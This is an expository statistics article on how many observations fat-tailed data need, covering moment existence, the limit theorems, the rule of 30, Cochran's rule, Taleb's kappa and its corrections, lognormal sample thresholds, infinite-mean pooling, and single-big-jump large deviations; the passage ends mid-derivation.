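# How many observations fat-tailed data need, and why forecasts from small samples mislead

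## Averages, tails and the theorems behind them

In a fat-tailed distribution, values many times larger than the typical one are rare but occur often enough to dominate totals and averages. Deaths in wars, losses from natural disasters and large market moves all behave roughly this way. The usual rules for judging an average estimated from a finite record (how far off it might be, how many observations are enough) rest on theorems about sums of random quantities, which describe what happens as the number of observations grows without limit. With fat tails, a record of realistic length can be too short for these theorems to give a good approximation.

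Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that the heights of Americans kept their real average of about 1.7 metres but followed a power law, meaning that the chance of exceeding a given height falls as a fixed power of that height. Then 180 million people would stand 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, at 381 metres. If someone measured these people in random order, the running average would stay well below 1.7 metres for long stretches, then jump when a giant was measured, even though the population had not changed. Someone who stopped just before the giant would report a low average and a small spread, and would have no reason in the data to doubt either.

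### Three distributions and one exponent

Observations are independent if knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others, and identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution. Statisticians abbreviate the two conditions together as i.i.d. Real data often meet neither condition, which usually makes estimation harder than in the i.i.d. case.

The Gaussian, or normal, distribution has the density

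f(x) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)),

where μ is the true mean and σ the standard deviation, the square root of the variance (the expected squared distance from the mean). Its tail collapses very fast. The chance of landing more than 2σ above the mean is about 1 in 44. Going out to 4σ divides that chance by about 700, and going on to 8σ divides it again by about 50 billion. Distributions whose tails fall at least exponentially fast, as this one's does, are thin-tailed.

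The Pareto distribution starts at a minimum value x_m and has

P(X > x) = (x_m/x)^α for x ≥ x_m, with density α·x_m^α·x^(−α−1).

When α = 3, each doubling of x divides the chance of exceeding x by 8, however large x already is.

The Student-t distribution is symmetric and has two fat tails. Its density is

f(x) = c·(1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2),

where ν is a parameter called the degrees of freedom and c is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Near the centre it resembles a Gaussian. Far out, the 1 in the bracket stops mattering, the density falls like x^(−(ν+1)), and the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−ν). As ν grows the whole curve approaches the Gaussian.

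The tail exponent α is defined by P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α) for large x. It is the α in the Pareto formula and equals ν for the Student-t, and in both cases a smaller α means a fatter tail. Some authors instead quote the exponent of the density, which is α + 1. Clauset does this in the war paper, so the remark that fluctuations are largest "for a scaling parameter of α < 3" refers to tail exponents below 2. The difference matters because a published exponent of 1.5 implies a finite mean if it is a tail exponent, but not if it is a density exponent.

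### Which moments exist

The k-th moment of X is the expected value of X^k. The first moment is the mean, and the second gives the variance. The third moment of X after centring and scaling is the skewness, E[((X − μ)/σ)³], which measures lopsidedness. The fourth is the kurtosis, E[((X − μ)/σ)⁴], which measures the weight of extreme values and equals 3 for a Gaussian.

To see which of these exist for a Pareto distribution, count only values up to some cap L:

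∫ x^k · α·x_m^α·x^(−α−1) dx, from x_m to L, = α·x_m^α · (L^(k−α) − x_m^(k−α))/(k − α).

As the cap L rises, the term L^(k−α) shrinks to zero if k is smaller than α, and the moment settles at α·x_m^k/(α − k). If k is larger than α, that term grows without bound. At k = α the integral is α·x_m^α·ln(L/x_m), which also grows without bound, though slowly. So every moment of order α and above is infinite. The same holds for any positive quantity with a tail like x^(−α), because whether the moment is finite depends only on the far end of the integral. The Student-t also takes negative values, so its odd moments at these orders combine an infinite positive part with an infinite negative part and are undefined rather than infinite.

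| Tail exponent | Mean | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α ≤ 1 | none | none | none | none |
| 1 < α ≤ 2 | finite | infinite | none | none |
| 2 < α ≤ 3 | finite | finite | infinite (Pareto) or undefined (Student-t) | infinite |
| 3 < α ≤ 4 | finite | finite | finite | infinite |
| α > 4 | finite | finite | finite | finite |

The formula for the mean also provides a check on the height illustration. If heights follow a strict Pareto distribution with a minimum of 17 centimetres and a mean of 1.7 metres, then α/(α − 1) = 10, so α is about 1.11 and the variance is infinite. In a population of 300 million, more than 50,000 people would then be taller than the Empire State Building. Clauset's counts are loose, and a strict Pareto distribution is more extreme than the paper's illustration.

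Any finite list of numbers has a finite average and variance, whatever produced it, so a sample cannot directly show that the underlying variance is infinite. The only sign is a sample variance that keeps rising, in jumps, as data accumulate.

### The limit theorems and what each needs

The law of large numbers concerns the sample mean, the average of the n observations. If the data are i.i.d. and the true mean is finite (α > 1), the probability that the sample mean misses the true mean by more than any fixed margin goes to zero as n grows. Without a finite mean, the law fails. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution (the Student-t with ν = 1), for which the average of a million observations has exactly the same distribution as a single observation.

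The central limit theorem describes the shape of the error in the sample mean. If the data are i.i.d. with a finite, non-zero variance (α > 2), then √n·(sample mean − μ)/σ approaches a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 as n grows. The familiar 95% confidence interval, the sample mean plus or minus 1.96σ/√n, comes from this result. In 1920 the Finnish mathematician Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg gave a more general condition, which doesn't require the observations to share one distribution. Roughly, values that are large compared with the spread of the whole sum must contribute a share of its variance that shrinks to zero as n grows, which rules out sums dominated by a few very large observations.

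When the variance is infinite a different limit takes over. A distribution is stable if adding two independent copies gives the same shape again, up to a shift and a change of scale. The Gaussian is stable, and so is the Cauchy. The generalised central limit theorem, which Paul Lévy first proved in full in 1937, covers i.i.d. data with a tail exponent below 2, provided the two tails keep a steady ratio to each other far out. Sums of such data, suitably centred, spread out like n^(1/α) where the classical theorem has √n, and their shape approaches a stable distribution whose tail exponent is the same α. Adding up more terms does not thin the tail. (At α = 2 exactly the limit is still Gaussian, with a scaling slightly larger than √n.)

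None of the three theorems gives a value of n at which the approximation becomes good. Draper and Guo (2021) start from this gap in *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem*. The gap was already present in Fisher's (1925) *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, which taught a generation of scientists to use the central limit theorem and described the mean of non-normal data as one that "usually tends to normality" as the sample grows.

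Finding the required n takes further knowledge of the distribution. For yes-or-no trials the distribution is fully known, and Jacob Bernoulli had a figure for n as early as 1713. As Draper and Guo recount, he showed that if an event has probability 0.6, the odds are better than 1,000 to 1 that its observed share in 25,500 trials lies within 0.02 of the true value. A Gaussian calculation reduces the number of trials to 6,498. For general distributions, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the Gaussian approximation by a constant times ρ/√n, where ρ is the expected cube of the absolute standardised value. For fat tails, ρ is finite only when α > 3, so the bound exists only in that case.

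The word "central" in "central limit theorem" has two readings. The mathematician George Pólya chose it in 1920 to mean important. Draper and Guo note that many French probabilists take it to refer to the centre of the distribution as opposed to its tails. The French reading is more useful here, because the centre of a sum's distribution becomes Gaussian well before its tails do.

### Where the rule of 30 comes from

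Many textbooks treat the sample mean as Gaussian once there are 30 observations or more, which is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem. The rule goes back to 1908, when William Sealy Gosset, a brewer at Guinness, published *The Probable Error of a Mean* under the name "Student". He wrote that everyone knew the normal curve was trustworthy only for large samples, but "no one has yet told us very clearly" where large samples begin. He addressed a narrow problem. In practice σ is unknown, so the analyst substitutes the sample standard deviation, which is itself uncertain when n is small. If the data are Gaussian, the standardised mean then follows a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. At 30 degrees of freedom the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.042, against 1.960 for the Gaussian, a difference of 4%. Beyond that point the analyst can use the Gaussian multiplier instead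 of the t-table.

Randahl (2024), in *This is not normal!*, looked for the origin of the rule and found little more than the closeness of the t-distribution to the Gaussian at 30, along with a suggestion from an online forum that a table of 30 rows fits on one page. A blog post by Monteagudo (2024), *Can I have the CLT, please*, traces the cut-off to Fisher's 1925 table, which by that account stopped at 30. Either way, as Randahl points out, the closeness of the two curves does not show whether the mean of *non-Gaussian* data has come close to either. Student assumed a Gaussian population and thought a departure from it would have to be "very extreme" to cause serious error, but a fat tail is such a departure.

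A better justification comes from survey sampling. The statistician William Cochran proposed that a 95% interval for a mean is reasonable when n exceeds 25 times the squared skewness of the population. Sugden, Smith and Jones (2000), in *Cochran's rule for simple random sampling*, derived this from a series expansion of the sample mean's distribution and extended it to intervals that use the sample's own standard deviation. The extended version, as Qing and Valliant report in *Extending Cochran's Sample Size Rule to Stratified Simple Random Sampling*, is

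n > 28 + 25 × skewness²,

and it aims to make a nominal 95% interval contain the true mean at least 94% of the time. With skewness near zero it gives about 30. So the textbook number does have a defence, for populations that are close to symmetric.

Even moderate skewness makes the normal approximation less accurate. The exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, is thin-tailed and has a skewness of 2. Hoglund (1991), in *Bounds for the Sample Size to Justify Normal Approximation*, calculated that about 118 exponential observations bring the overall coverage of a 95% interval within one percentage point of its target. Overall coverage understates the error, because the interval misses too often on one side and too rarely on the other, and the two errors largely cancel. Getting each side within half a point takes 1,144 observations. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should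 Know about the Bootstrap*, required each side to be within a tenth of its nominal 2.5%, or 0.25 points, and arrived at 5,000. The two results are consistent, since halving the permitted one-sided error quadruples the required sample. One-sided errors matter to anyone estimating a risk. In a set of 1,664 telephone repair times that Hesterberg examined, the interval fell entirely below the true mean about 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%.

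Some evidence also supports the rule. Randahl simulated some 22 billion regressions, with samples from 4 to 10,000, and found that if either variable was symmetric, the test statistics usually followed their textbook distribution at n = 4. When both variables were strongly log-normal (their logarithms were Gaussian), the statistics did not follow that distribution even at n = 10,000, yet the worst false-positive rate at n = 30 was only about 6% instead of 5%. This is reassuring for testing whether a slope is zero, but much less so for estimating a mean, and a log-normal variable, however skewed, still has finite moments of every order.

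Cochran's rule, which bases the minimum sample size on skewness, is unreliable for a Pareto variable, whose skewness is finite only for α > 3. Applied literally, the original rule requires 540 observations at α = 5, 1,250 at α = 4, about 3,500 at α = 3.5 and about 60,000 at α = 3.1. At α = 3 and below it requires infinitely many, although the central limit theorem still holds down to α = 2. The rule can also give too small a sample size. A Student-t distribution with α a little above 3 is symmetric, so its skewness is zero and the extended formula requires only 29 observations, even though the kurtosis is infinite.

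Putting the sample's own skewness into the formula doesn't solve the problem, because the size of a sample limits how skewed it can be. The skewness of n numbers can never exceed (n − 2)/√(n − 1), which is 5.2 for n = 30. Qing and Valliant describe a tax study of 3,826 employees whose research costs had a skewness of 9.25, so a simple random sample would need 2,169 of them, more than half. With the skewness of a random sample of 30 employees, the formula could never have given a figure above 704. Qing and Valliant reduced the requirement to 38 by dividing the employees into bands by cost and including both members of the top band. That works because a company has a complete list of its employees and can identify those with the largest costs, which nobody can do for future wars or floods.

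## How many observations the sample mean needs

Cochran's rule fails for fat tails because it depends on the skewness, which can be infinite. A replacement has to work for every distribution with a finite mean. The mean absolute deviation, which is the expected absolute distance from the true mean, does. *On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean* (2014) gives this as a reason to prefer it to the standard deviation.

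Let S_n be the sum of n i.i.d. observations with true mean μ, and let

M(n) = E|S_n − nμ|

be its mean absolute deviation. M(1) is then the spread of a single observation. The sample mean is S_n/n, so on average it misses the true mean by M(n)/n. For a Gaussian, positive and negative errors partly cancel, M(n) equals √n·M(1), and the average miss falls as 1/√n. If nothing cancelled, M(n) would equal n·M(1), and averaging would gain nothing.

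### Kappa

Most distributions fall between these two cases. The former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2018), in *A Pre-asymptotic Metric for Fat-tailedness*, proposed a number, kappa (κ), to locate them:

M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2−κ)), or κ = 2 − log n / log(M(n)/M(1)),

with natural logarithms here and below. A Gaussian has κ = 0 at every n, and κ = 1 means that averaging doesn't help at all. For other distributions κ generally changes with n, which makes it a pre-asymptotic measure: it describes a sample of a given size and not a limit. The journal version, Taleb (2019), *How much data do you need?*, has the practical question as its title.

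Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, tabulated κ for the two standard fat-tailed families. A selection:

| α | Pareto, n = 2 | Student-t, n = 2 | Pareto, n = 30 | Student-t, n = 30 | Pareto, n = 100 | Student-t, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.829 | 0.792 | 0.787 | 0.765 | 0.771 | 0.756 |
| 1.5 | 0.724 | 0.647 | 0.650 | 0.609 | 0.631 | 0.587 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.465 | 0.484 | 0.387 | 0.449 | 0.352 |
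| 2.5 | 0.517 | 0.359 | 0.386 | 0.256 | 0.341 | 0.227 |
| 3 | 0.465 | 0.290 | 0.325 | 0.191 | 0.281 | 0.159 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.209 | 0.253 | 0.126 | 0.211 | 0.093 |

For a Pareto with α = 3, κ is 0.281 at n = 100, which means that the sum of 100 terms has 14.6 times the spread of one term, where a Gaussian sum would have 10 times. The table also shows that κ depends on more than the tail exponent. For two terms, a Pareto with α = 3 and a Student-t with α = 2 have the same κ, 0.465, although the Pareto has a finite variance and the Student-t doesn't. The Pareto's lopsidedness slows the cancelling of errors as much as the Student-t's fatter tails do.

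Kappa can be negative for distributions flatter than the Gaussian. For the uniform distribution, kappa is −0.41 at n = 2, although Taleb expected negative values only from distributions with two separate peaks.

Taleb treats any κ above 0.15 as a sign that the normal approximation is unreliable, but a lower κ doesn't guarantee that the approximation is safe. The exponential distribution has κ = 0.09 at n = 30, yet Hoglund's one-sided criterion requires more than a thousand observations from it. κ is based on the average size of the sample mean's error, so it doesn't show how often a confidence interval misses on one side rather than the other.

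### Matching a Gaussian sample

Suppose a fat-tailed variable and a Gaussian one have the same M(1). How many fat-tailed observations give a sample mean as accurate, on average, as n_g Gaussian observations? By the definition of κ, the average miss of the fat-tailed mean is

M(n)/n = M(1)·n^(−(1−κ)/(2−κ)),

and that of the Gaussian mean is M(1)·n_g^(−1/2). Setting the two equal gives

n = n_g^((2−κ)/(2(1−κ))).

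Here κ has to be the value at n itself, so finding n takes some trial and error.

Taleb's published answers for matching 30 Gaussian observations are 120 for a Student-t with α = 3 and 543 for a Pareto with α = 3. They don't follow from the definition. They come from a different formula, which Taleb calls a simple approximation:

n ≈ n_g^(1/(1−κ)), with κ taken at n = 2.

The printed approximation gives 120 observations for κ = 0.29 and 543 for κ = 0.46 (the tabulated 0.465 would give 577). Its exponent lacks a factor of 1 − κ/2 that is in the exponent derived above. Restoring that factor lowers the two answers to about 60 and 130. These are still too high because they use the κ for two terms, which is too high for a sample of dozens. The September 2025 revision of the book still prints the approximation and both figures.

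For the Student-t with α = 3 no approximation is necessary, because Taleb derived the exact growth of M(n):

M(n)/M(1) = e^n · n^(−n) · Γ(n+1, n) − 1,

where Γ(n+1, n) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^n·e^(−t) from n to infinity. Thirty Gaussian observations leave an average miss of M(1)/√30, or 0.1826·M(1). The exact formula gives 0.1837·M(1) at n = 43 and 0.1817·M(1) at n = 44. So the answer is 44, about one and a half times the Gaussian number and not four times.

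The sum of Pareto variables has no such convenient formula, but we can interpolate κ from the table. The values of 0.325 at n = 30 and 0.281 at n = 100 give about 0.298 at n = 62. The corresponding exponent is 1.213, and 30 raised to that power is 62. The Pareto therefore needs about twice as many observations as the Gaussian, whereas the published figure implies eighteen times as many.

A separate argument, which uses neither κ nor any simulation, rules out the published figures. A mean absolute deviation can never exceed the standard deviation. The standard deviation of a sum of n terms is σ√n, so the average miss of the sample mean is at most σ/√n. That bound falls to the Gaussian's M(1)/√n_g once

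n = n_g·(σ/M(1))².

For the Student-t with α = 3, σ/M(1) is π/2, so 75 observations are enough. For the Pareto with α = 3, σ² is 0.75 and M(1) is 4/9 when the minimum value is 1, so 114 observations are enough.

The gap between the two formulas widens as the tail gets fatter. The sample sizes below all match 30 Gaussian observations. Those calculated from the definition use Taleb's kappas when α is 2 or more. For α = 1.5, they use the limiting stable distribution with a correction for finite n.

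| α | Pareto, definition | Pareto, printed approximation | Student-t, definition | Student-t, printed approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51 | 290 | 38 | 74 |
| 3 | 62 | 577 | 44 | 120 |
| 2.5 | 75 | 1,140 | 52 | 200 |
| 2 | 120 | 4,350 | 78 | 577 |
| 1.5 | 470 | 225,000 | 310 | 15,300 |

Two of Taleb's qualitative points still hold after the correction. The one-sided Pareto needs more data than the symmetric Student-t with the same tail exponent, and there is no sudden improvement at α = 2, where the variance becomes finite. The claim that a moderately fat tail multiplies the data requirement many times over no longer holds, at least for the average miss.

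The same arithmetic applies to diversification, since adding an independent holding to an equally weighted portfolio steadies its return just as adding an observation steadies a mean. Taleb puts κ at 0.3 to 0.7 for single stocks and about 0.2 for the S&P 500 index. If κ stayed at 0.5, a portfolio would need 1,000 independent stocks to be as stable as one with 100 Gaussian holdings, while the printed approximation would give 10,000. Stocks are not independent, so neither number is a recommended portfolio size.

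### What "the same spread" means

These comparisons hold M(1) fixed, and the result changes if the standard deviation is held fixed instead. For i.i.d. data with a finite variance, the root-mean-square error of the sample mean is exactly σ/√n at every n, whatever the shape of the distribution. A fat-tailed variable therefore needs no more observations than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation to reach the same root-mean-square error. With 30 observations, the average absolute error is even about 5% smaller for a Student-t with α = 3 than for a Gaussian with the same σ.

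The extra data requirement at α = 3 therefore comes from matching the two variables by mean absolute deviation, M(1), rather than by standard deviation, σ. M(1) is still the more natural choice when starting from data, because σ in a fat-tailed distribution depends heavily on values that a modest sample may not contain. But anyone who quotes "44 instead of 30" should add that the two variables have equal mean absolute deviations. Even when two sample means have the same average error, their chances of a very large error can differ, because the tails of a sum behave differently from its centre.

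### Does kappa fall slowly?

Taleb shows that for the Student-t with α = 3, κ between 1 and n falls towards zero like 1/log(n). He calls this rate "excruciatingly slow" and concludes that even the sum of a million terms doesn't behave like a Gaussian. The rate is correct, but it is weak evidence for his conclusion.

Suppose that after the first few terms M(n) grows exactly as it would for a Gaussian, so that M(n) = c·√n·M(1) for some constant c. Putting this into the definition gives

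κ = 4·log c / (log n + 2·log c).

So κ falls like 1/log(n) even once M(n) grows as the square root of n. This is because the formula compares M(n) with M(1), so it always includes the first few terms, where errors cancelled less well. κ falls at the same rate for any finite-variance distribution with c different from 1. This includes the thin-tailed exponential distribution, with c² = 1.18, although nobody regards a sum of a million exponential waiting times as far from Gaussian in this respect.

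For the Student-t with α = 3, c² = π/2. As samples grow, the number of Student-t observations needed to match a Gaussian sample approaches π/2 times the Gaussian number. For 30 Gaussian observations, that ratio gives 47, slightly more than the 44 needed at this small size. The product κ·log(n) tends to 4·log c = log(π²/4), about 0.90. The paper and the book omit the logarithm and print the limit as π²/4, about 2.47. At n = 1,000,000, κ is still 0.063, although M(n) is within 0.03% of its limiting form.

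A better test is a local kappa, which compares M(n+1) with M(n) and so excludes the early terms. For the Student-t with α = 3, Taleb's exact formula gives M(n)/M(1) as very nearly √(πn/2) − 1/3, so the local κ falls like 0.53/√n, to about 0.05 at n = 100 and 0.005 at n = 10,000. For the exponential it falls like 1/(3n), to about 0.003 at n = 100. The fat-tailed variable converges more slowly than the thin-tailed one, a difference that is not visible in their shared 1/log(n) rate, but 0.53/√n is not excruciatingly slow.

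When α is close to 2, M(n)/√n converges to its limit very slowly. For a Pareto with α = 2.1, which has a finite variance, the gap shrinks roughly like n^(−0.05), so halving it takes about a million times as much data, and no realistic record comes near the limit. In the long run this Pareto needs 13.9 times as many observations as a Gaussian with the same M(1). To match 30 Gaussian observations, however, it needs only about three and a half times as many. In this range, the limiting Gaussian formula is accurate only for samples far larger than the analyst has, even with the correct σ.

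### The lognormal

The tail of a lognormal variable falls more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power, so the lognormal is neither thin-tailed nor fat-tailed in the terms used here. How its sample mean behaves depends almost entirely on σ, the standard deviation of the variable's logarithm.

A lognormal with σ = 0.25 needs about 31 observations to match 30 Gaussian ones. With σ = 1 it needs about 55, fewer than a Pareto with α = 3. With σ = 2 the standard-deviation bound guarantees only that 863 are enough. Taleb reports that κ goes to 0 as n grows for any fixed σ, so the lognormal eventually averages like a Gaussian. But if σ grows while n stays fixed, κ goes to 1 and averaging becomes useless, as it is for a variable with no mean. The mathematician Michail Loulakis supplied the proof of this second limit.

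Which limit describes a given sample depends on how n compares with some threshold that rises with σ. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, provide it. Importance sampling is a simulation method that estimates an average under one distribution by drawing from another and weighting each draw. The weights are positive and have a true mean of 1. In the simplest case the estimate is just the sample mean of the weights, so the theorem applies to any positive variable W with mean 1. It states that a sample of roughly

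exp(E[W·log W])

is both necessary and sufficient for the sample mean to come close to 1.

For a lognormal scaled to have mean 1, E[W·log W] is σ²/2, so the threshold is e^(σ²/2) observations. Most of the mean comes from values near e^(σ²/2), which lie about σ standard deviations above the centre on the logarithmic scale. Such values turn up about once in e^(σ²/2) observations, give or take a modest factor, and until some appear, the sample is missing most of what makes up the mean. The threshold is about 90 observations for σ = 3, 3,000 for σ = 4 and 270,000 for σ = 5.

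The usual variance calculation gives a far larger sample size. At σ = 5, the root-mean-square error falls to the size of the mean only after 72 billion observations. Chatterjee and Diaconis conclude that the variance is "a poor measure of accuracy" in problems with such long tails, because it is dominated by values so rare that most samples never contain them, and the sample mean is usually accurate enough without them.

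Their threshold locates the required number of observations only roughly, on a logarithmic scale. For a lognormal, the uncertain zone extends by a factor of the order of e^σ on either side, which at σ = 5 means about 150 times more or fewer observations. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes this gap with a necessary and sufficient condition for the estimate to converge. Even the rough threshold helps with an old dispute over whether wealth follows a lognormal or a Pareto distribution. Taleb argues that the answer matters little in practice when σ is high, which seems right for the mean of a sample much smaller than the threshold.

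### Infinite variance

When α lies between 1 and 2, the standard deviation is infinite, so the bound based on it no longer applies and the sample mean converges more slowly. By the generalised central limit theorem, M(n) grows like n^(1/α), so the average miss falls only as n^(−(1−1/α)). At α = 2, the sum spreads like √(n·log n) and the average miss falls like √(log n / n), which is only slightly worse than in the Gaussian case. However, the distribution of the sum takes longer to approach its limiting shape, and *Slow Convergence in Generalized Central Limit Theorems* (2017) describes convergence as "at best logarithmic" when the scaling contains a logarithm of this kind.

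| Tail exponent | Average miss falls like | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| α > 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| α = 2 | √(log n / n) | a little over 4 times |
| α = 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| α = 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| α = 1.16 | n^(−0.14) | about 150 times |
| α ≤ 1 | does not fall | no amount is enough |

These are long-run rates, and for α just above 2 the long run is very long.

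Ignoring constants, matching n_g Gaussian observations takes roughly n_g^(α/(2(α−1))) observations. For α = 1.5 and n_g = 30, this is 30^1.5, or about 164. The constants matter because a Pareto's M(n) rises faster over its first few terms than later. Including them gives the earlier table's figure of about 470.

The best-known case is the "80/20" rule, under which the top fifth of a population holds four fifths of the total. In a Pareto distribution this corresponds to α = log 5/log 4, or about 1.16. The matching exponent is then 3.6, so the mean needs about 30^3.6, or 210,000, observations before constants and about 350,000 with them. Taleb, who uses α ≈ 1.14, states that such a variable needs more than 10^9 more observations than the Gaussian. For that α, the definition of κ gives about a million before constants. The 10^9 figure again comes from the printed approximation.

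Elsewhere in the same book, Taleb gives a larger figure for the 80/20 case, at least 10^11. That calculation is correct but uses a different basis for comparison. It concerns stable distributions, for which M(n) = n^(1/α)·M(1) holds exactly, and it gives the Gaussian and the fat-tailed variable equal *scale parameters*, the constants that set the width of a stable curve. With the scale parameter fixed, M(1) grows as α approaches 1, and at α = 1.14 it is 4.3 times the Gaussian's. Because the error falls so slowly as the sample grows, offsetting that factor takes about 150,000 times as much data, which accounts for the whole difference between a million and 10^11. For α = 1.5, the number of observations needed is 164 with equal M(1) and 567 with equal scale parameters.

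Because the answer depends so much on the standard of accuracy, it may be more useful to fix the relative accuracy. For the average error to fall to 10% of the true mean, a Pareto variable needs about 16 observations if α = 3, about 95 if α = 2, about 1,350 if α = 1.5, and about 140 million in the 80/20 case. The corrected calculation therefore still supports the core of Taleb's warning for tails as fat as the 80/20 case, whether or not the required number is a billion. The sample mean of an 80/20 quantity is close to useless at any sample size a historian or an insurer is likely to have.

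### Infinite mean

If α is 1 or less, a Pareto variable has no finite mean, so M(n) is infinite and κ is undefined. An analyst can still compute a sample mean without noticing that there is no finite mean for it to estimate. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) explains that when a positive variable has an infinite mean, its sample mean goes to infinity with probability 1 as n grows, so simulation methods based on averaging don't work. The paper calls this point simple but includes it because practitioners can overlook it.

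Brown and Tukey's *Some Distributions of Sample Means* (1946) showed that the mean of many observations can be less informative than a single observation, using examples built from Gaussian variables. If Z is standard Gaussian, 1/Z² has a tail exponent of 1/2, and the average of ten independent copies has the same distribution as ten times a single copy. For tails this fat, the distribution of the sample mean grows flatter as the sample grows.

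Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that a weighted average of independent Pareto losses with the same α ≤ 1 is more likely than a single loss to exceed any threshold above the minimum loss, provided at least two of the losses have positive weights. The result holds for every finite n and for moderate thresholds as well as extreme ones.

A small case shows the main idea of the proof. When α = 1 and the minimum loss is 1, a single loss exceeds 10 with probability 1/10. The average of two independent losses exceeds 10 whenever either loss exceeds 19, because the other is at least 1. Each loss exceeds 19 with probability 1/19, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (18/19)², or 10.2%, which is already more than 10%. Including the cases in which neither loss exceeds 19 but their sum exceeds 20 raises the probability to 11.5%. Chen and colleagues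 extend the argument to n losses by induction, and to smaller α by noting that a Pareto variable with α below 1 is a convex, increasing function of one with α = 1.

This reverses the usual case for pooling in insurance. Members who share such losses equally pay less when their own loss occurs, but they also contribute whenever anyone else has one. The second effect outweighs the first at every threshold, so a pool member is more likely to exhaust any given reserve than someone who bears one loss alone. If the Pareto variables are gains, for example from research projects, the same inequality favours diversification. Later work has widened the class of distributions with this property, and *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (Zeng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which it also holds for the total of a random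 number of losses.

Chen and colleagues prove that when identically distributed variables have a finite mean, an average of them with positive weights can be at least as likely as a single variable to exceed every threshold only if all the variables are equal. The average has the same expected value as each variable, so it can't be more likely to exceed some thresholds without being less likely to exceed others.

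Real losses are bounded, since even a war can't kill more people than are alive. Any ceiling makes the mean finite, but a distant one doesn't make the mean much easier to estimate in practice. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1, except that any loss above a million times the minimum counts as exactly a million times the minimum. The true mean is then 14.8 times the minimum. With a million observations, the root-mean-square error of the sample mean is still about 10% of the true mean.

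## Why the centre of a sum becomes Gaussian before its tails

Kappa measures only the average error of a sample mean. The mean of a fat-tailed sample can have nearly the same average error as that of a Gaussian sample and still be thousands of times more likely to be very far off. This is consistent with the central limit theorem, because the number of observations needed for the Gaussian approximation depends on how far from the centre it has to hold.

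### Two ways for a sum to be large

Suppose 1,000 independent observations, each with true mean 0 and standard deviation 1, add up to more than 190. The standard deviation of the sum is √1000, or 31.6, so 190 is six standard deviations above the mean. One way to reach it is for the observations to be 0.19 too high on average, with none standing out. The Gaussian formula puts the chance of this at about one in a billion.

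Alternatively, 999 observations roughly cancel as usual and the remaining one is close to 190, which probabilists call a single big jump. If the observations follow a Student-t distribution with α = 3, each has about a 3 in 100 million chance of exceeding 190. Any of the 1,000 could be the large one, so the total chance is about 3 in 100,000, roughly 30,000 times the Gaussian figure.

Two medium-sized jumps are a much less likely explanation. The chance that two of the 1,000 observations each exceed 95 is about 3 in 100 million, a thousandth of the chance of one jump to 190. With a power-law tail, halving the size of a jump makes it only 2^α times as likely, which doesn't make up for needing two of them. By contrast, two standard Gaussian observations that total x are far more likely to share the total equally, because the density is proportional to exp(−x²/4) for an equal split and to exp(−x²/2)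 if one supplies all of it. For exponential observations every split is equally likely, which puts them on the boundary between the two patterns.

If α is below 2, an extreme sum practically always comes from a single very large summand. Pinelis (2021), in *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand*, proved for symmetric distributions that when the sum exceeds a very high level x, almost certainly exactly one summand exceeds x and the others are small compared with x, both individually and in total. If α is above 2, an extreme sum can come either from one very large summand or from many moderate deviations adding up, and which dominates depends on how far out x is.

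### Adding the two probabilities

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. For observations with mean 0, variance 1 and α > 2, the approximation adds the chances of the two mechanisms:

P(S_n > x) ≈ [1 − Φ(x/√n)] + n·P(X > x).

The result goes back to A. V. Nagaev, who published on the problem in 1969, and S. V. Nagaev, whose 1979 paper contains a standard version. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023) state its conditions in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*. The observations must be i.i.d. with a finite variance, and their right tail must fall like x^(−α) with α > 2, up to a factor that varies more slowly than any power. E|X|^(2+δ) must also be finite for some δ > 0, which in effect restricts the left tail. Under these conditions, the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as n grows, uniformly over all x ≥ √n.

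Authors differ on how strict the condition on the left tail has to be. *Uniform Estimate for Distributions of the Sum of i.i.d. Random Variables* (Fushiya and Kusuoka, 2010) attributes to Nagaev a version that requires the left tail to fall faster than x^(−(α+2)), which excludes the symmetric Student-t. *Large deviation probabilities for sums of censored random variables* (Chong and Borovkov, 2025) reports the exact requirement, which is much weaker: the part of the variance due to observations larger than t in absolute value must shrink faster than 1/log t as t grows. Any distribution whose tails both have an exponent above 2 meets this requirement, including the Student-t with α = 3.

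A related theorem applies directly to the sample mean and doesn't need a finite variance. S. V. Nagaev (1981), in *On the asymptotic behaviour of one-sided large deviation probabilities*, proved that for α > 1 the jump term alone is enough once x grows at least in proportion to n. A sample mean that exceeds the true mean by a fixed margin ε corresponds to x = εn, so

P(sample mean > true mean + ε) ≈ n·P(X > εn) ≈ C·ε^(−α)·n^(−(α−1)).

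With 1,000 Student-t observations and α = 3, the sample mean has about a 2 in a million chance of being more than half a standard deviation (of a single observation) too high. The Gaussian formula gives about 10^(−56). Doubling the number of observations, n, divides the chance of an error this large by only four at α = 3, whereas with thin tails the chance falls exponentially in n.

### Where the jump takes over

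Let z = x/√n be the distance from the mean in standard deviations of the sum. For large z, the Gaussian term is close to exp(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)), and the jump term is

n·C·(z√n)^(−α) = C·z^(−α)·n^(−(α−2)/2).

Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

z²/2 = ((α−2)/2)·log n + (α−1)·log z − log(C√(2π)).

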